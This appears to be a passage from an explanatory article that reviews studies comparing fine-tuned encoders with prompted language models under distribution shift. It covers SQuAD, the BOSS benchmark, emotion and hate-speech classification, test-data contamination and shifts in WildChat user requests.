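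Researchers fitted a trend line through the fully fine-tuned models and measured how far other models lay above it. Encoders, decoders and models that combine the two all fell close to the line after full fine-tuning. Models with only a small share of their weights trained also fell close to it, as did models trained with two methods meant to increase robustness. Zero-shot and in-context models lay well above the line.

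A model can lie above the line without doing better on the other datasets than a model on the line. Suppose the line predicts an average of 55 on the other datasets for a model that scores 80 on SQuAD, and 65 for one that scores 92. A prompted model that scores 80 on SQuAD and averages 65 on the other datasets is then 10 points above the line, while a fine-tuned model that scores 92 and has the same average is on it. Similarly, in the real results, the best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and about the same on the other datasets.

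Fine-tuned models get a boost on SQuAD from training on it, and much of that boost disappears on other datasets. A zero-shot model doesn't get this boost, so its position above the line partly reflects a lower SQuAD score.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT models on small samples of SQuAD. As the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the models' SQuAD scores improved, but their distance above the ordinary trend line shrank. Robustness also depended on how the models produced answers. Models with a new layer that marks the start and end of the answer in the passage stayed near the line when fine-tuned on few examples. Models that learned to write out the answer, as they would in response to a prompt, were more robust. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that training models to write out answers preserves some of their zero-shot ability.

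SearchQA, the set of quiz-show clues, was an exception. Most prompted models had no extra robustness on it, though GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and OPT (175 billion) still did better than the rest.

### Prompting or fewer examples?

Studies that compare prompting with fine-tuning usually prompt a larger model with a handful of examples and fine-tune a smaller one on tens of thousands, so model size and the amount of data vary along with the method. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) used the same models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples for both methods. The two methods generalized about equally well to test sets designed to expose shortcuts, with large variation in both.

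This suggests that updating the weights is not harmful in itself. Awadalla and colleagues' results with 16 to 1,024 examples support this, since models moved towards the ordinary trend as they trained on more of SQuAD. A model probably needs many examples from one source before it depends on that source's peculiarities. Prompting is still useful despite Mosbach and colleagues' finding, because in practice developers fine-tune small models on large datasets and prompt large ones with few examples.

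### GPT-3.5 on BOSS

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues used BOSS, their benchmark of difficult shifts, to compare fine-tuned T5 and DeBERTa models with two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompts in these results contained examples from the dataset that the smaller models had trained on.

| Task | Test data | Fine-tuned model | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
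|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | 90.9 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| | DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
| | SST | 75.2 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| Inference | MultiNLI (ID) | 89.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| | ContractNLI | 37.1 | 55.3 | 49.6 |
| | WANLI | 63.3 | 53.3 | 49.5 |
| Named entities | Few-NERD (ID) | 79.9 | 48.6 | 40.2 |
| | CoNLL | 69.1 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD (ID) | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
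| | NewsQA | 63.8 | 54.8 | 50.4 |
| | SearchQA | 37.5 | 69.6 | 64.1 |

The fine-tuned models beat the prompted ones on all the in-distribution datasets, often by a wide margin. Results were mixed on the 15 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets, where text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model on nine and GPT-3.5-turbo beat it on seven. Yuan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that developers should prefer large language models with in-context learning for OOD data.

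The OpenAI models won mostly on adversarial or synthetic tests. On the nine natural shifts, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 54.5 and the fine-tuned models 54.2, while text-davinci-003 averaged 59.2. The tests were also chosen based only on a fine-tuned model's failures, which favoured the OpenAI models.

Some models probably score high on the toxicity tests because they give nearly every comment the same label. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 89.7% on Civil Comments and 20.2% on AdvCivil, while T0-3B, a smaller prompted model, scored 10.6% and 80.9%. We would expect this if LLaMA-7B called nearly every comment harmless and T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic. GPT-3.5-turbo's 80.6% on AdvCivil is far above the fine-tuned model's score, but seems no better than the score from always answering "toxic".

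Prompts with examples from the new source did not reliably work better than prompts with examples from the familiar one. Text-davinci-003's accuracy on tweets fell from 68.9% to 65.1% when the prompt contained tweets instead of Amazon reviews. But in question answering, GPT-3.5-turbo's score on NewsQA rose from 50.4 to 56.6 with NewsQA examples, perhaps because they showed the model how long an answer should be.

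### Current models on emotions

These results are more than three years old. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested much newer systems on labelling social media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The texts came from ten datasets in five languages. They scored the systems by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels.

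The prompted systems included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and two "decision models", Jev and OpenAI Decisions. A decision model takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of text. OpenAI Decisions runs on GPT-6 Luna, and their scores were equivalent, so this output format did not change the quality.

The researchers compared these systems with two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, which had already been trained to classify emotions. They fine-tuned each encoder on one dataset at a time and tested it on all the datasets. The first column shows the average over the eight datasets that were not in XLM-EMO's earlier training data.

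| System | Mean of eight datasets | BRIGHTER (German) | GoEmotions (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai, trained on the same dataset | 69.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on the same dataset | 69.0 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| tabularisai, trained on another dataset | 53.6 | 56.0 | 51.7 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on another dataset | 59.6 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 68.0 | 85.4 | 56.3 |
| Jev, zero-shot | 67.9 | 84.5 | 59.8 |
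| Qwen3.5-2B, zero-shot | 53.3 | 48.0 | 58.8 |

A zero-shot model has no training source, so it has no generalization gap in the usual sense. It can still be compared with fine-tuned models by target drop, which is how far a model scores below one trained on the new source. The target drop is about 16 points for tabularisai and 9.5 for XLM-EMO, but GPT-6 Luna scores only about 1 point below the version of either encoder trained on the new source. The test sets are too small to rule out a true difference of 4 to 5 points between GPT-6 Luna and those versions.

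The encoders would have trailed Jev even with a better choice of training dataset. When the best other dataset for each test was picked after seeing the results, Jev led tabularisai by an average of 7.1 points and XLM-EMO by 4.8. Fine-tuning on a different dataset made XLM-EMO worse. The public version scored 61.6 without further training, 2 points more than the fine-tuned versions.

The averages combine very different results. GPT-6 Luna led the encoders by at least 14 points on BRIGHTER, where they had only 1,388 training texts, but trailed by more than 20 points on GoEmotions, where they had 24,802. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a dataset outside the study, Jev could plausibly score about 20 points higher or lower than an encoder trained on that dataset.

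GoEmotions may also use "joy" unusually, because its label combines many different positive emotions. Jev labelled 306 of the dataset's 2,034 joyful texts as angry, while the encoder trained on GoEmotions did so for 126. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning helped because the encoder learned this dataset's convention, which would be useless or harmful on another dataset.

Prompting a small model brought little benefit. Qwen3.5-2B, with 2 billion parameters, scored about the same as tabularisai trained on the wrong dataset. It was also sensitive to the prompt. Its scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across four prompts that varied the wording and the order of the answers, compared with about 1 point for the three leading systems. It chose the first answer listed about a third of the time, although each emotion appeared equally often in every position.

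Decision models also gave more reliable confidence values than encoders. Their expected calibration error was 9 to 10 points, while the encoders' was about 13 on their own dataset and 20 to 23 on others. Temperature scaling removed most of these differences, but the researchers set the temperature using labelled texts from the new dataset. GPT-6 Luna answered only in text, without probabilities for the four emotions.

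### Hate speech and a shortcut in the data

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) found an even larger difference in hate-speech detection. They trained BERT on one of three collections of social media posts and tested it on another, which gives six shifts. They also prompted Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with ten different wordings and averaged the results. Each prompt contained two example posts from outside the three collections. AUROC here is the probability that a hateful post gets a higher score than a harmless one.

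BERT averaged 67.2% on the new collections and Llama averaged 87.4%. OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public, reached 87.3%, but OLMo-1B, a much smaller version, reached 65.4%, less than BERT.

The obstacle for BERT was a lack of suitable training data, not its design. BERT reached 86.1% when it was trained on the posts from the new collection that Llama had labeled most confidently. When it was trained instead on 2,000 human labels from that collection, it reached 89.1%, slightly more than Llama.

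One of the collections, HatEval, also provides direct evidence about shortcuts. Posts with certain hashtags or words are labeled hateful at different rates in its official training and test sets. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by splitting the training set into new training and test parts. In one procedure, they trained BERT on Llama's labels and 2,000 human labels, then evaluated it on both the official test set and the new one.

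| Model | New split of the training set | Official test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first trained on the Davidson collection | 87.1 | 65.7 |
| BERT, first trained on the HateXplain collection | 86.5 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 79.9 | 76.3 |

BERT scored about 7 points higher than Llama on the new split but 8 to 11 points lower on the official test set. Both sets of test posts come from HatEval, so BERT had probably learned links between words and labels that held only in the official training set. Llama, which had not been trained on those labels for this task, lost just 3.6 points from the new split to the official test set.

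### Where fine-tuning still helps

Fine-tuned encoders remain strong when the test data resemble the training data. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared them with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, including IMDb and SST-2. The encoders matched or often beat the prompted models at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost, but the study included no shifted data.

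How well prompted models compare with fine-tuned ones also depends on the type of label. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment, which people can judge without special instructions. Most prompted models did worse than fine-tuned encoders on genre and topic, where the labels follow detailed guidelines.

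Fine-tuned models can lose a lot of accuracy and still outperform zero-shot ones. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (2026), encoders trained on one collection of news sentences lost 15 to 21 points on another. Fine-tuned RoBERTa still reached a macro-F1 of 70 there, while the best zero-shot model got 54. The zero-shot models were small networks such as RoBERTa and BART, so the result does not apply to GPT-6 Luna. It does show that skipping task training doesn't help if the model can't do the task well in the first place.

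Training on many datasets may combine the benefits of prompting and fine-tuning. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter language model trained on instructions and labelled examples for a range of hate-speech tasks. When tested on a dataset left out of training, the model generally did better than the same model with a zero-shot prompt. Training on a single source from another domain is riskier. For models that grade other models' answers, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends zero-shot prompting of a large model over fine-tuning on out-of-domain data.

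### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

A zero-shot model has no labelled training data for the task, so by the usual definition either every dataset is OOD or the term doesn't apply. Its pretraining text is a poor substitute because developers often don't publish it and it may cover most public sources. Yuan and colleagues say it is unclear which of their datasets are OOD for large language models. They consider a shift in time the only certain case, and testing for it requires data from after the model's training data ends.

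Prompted models could owe part of their success to having seen the test data during pretraining. Shubeli and colleagues searched OLMo's public pretraining data and found between a third and three fifths of the hate-speech test posts in it. This does not prove that the model had memorized the posts, or that their labels were there too. They then tested OLMo-7B on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, after removing every statement that matched the pretraining data. The model's AUROC was still 87.0%. It can therefore do well without having seen exact copies of the test data, although some of the remaining statements could still resemble texts in the pretraining data.

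GPT-6 Luna and Jev did far worse on GoEmotions than an encoder trained on its labels, even though the dataset is public and may have been in their training data. If they did see it, they did not learn to reproduce its labels.

High scores on public datasets are still weak evidence about private or future text. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, then fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. It lists new dialects, laws and software tools as possible shifts for language models, and recommends continued monitoring rather than a single test.

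### Shifts in what users ask

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied changes in people's requests instead of changes between datasets. They took the English requests from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024, and divided them by time, by place, and by how early and how often people used the service.

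The shift was measured with MAUVE, which compares two collections of text through their vector representations and gives similar collections a score near 1. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other. The average score was 0.61 between user groups, 0.54 between periods and 0.05 between places. Later requests tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format. Heavy users often sent the same template with small changes.

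The researchers then fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on requests and answers from one part of WildChat. They compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on the part used for testing. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better answer.

| Shift | Model from the other part lost | It won | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
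| Place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

The average loss of 73% that the paper reports is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in accuracy. A model could lose most comparisons by giving slightly worse answers each time. The effect of time is also much smaller than the average suggests.

Measured shift doesn't explain the pattern, since user groups differ less than periods by MAUVE but have twice the loss rate. The training sets partly explain it. For periods, the better-placed model trained on all requests up to the test month, which included the other model's time span. For user groups and places, the two models trained on data from separate groups. Repeated templates may have widened the difference, because a model trained on a heavy user's requests could have learned from near-copies of the test requests.

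The experiment shows that a language model fine-tuned on one group's requests can do worse on another group's requests than a model trained on those requests. The gap was at least as large for the 14-billion-parameter model as for the smaller ones. All of these models were fine-tuned on the requests of particular users, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Luna does when its users change.
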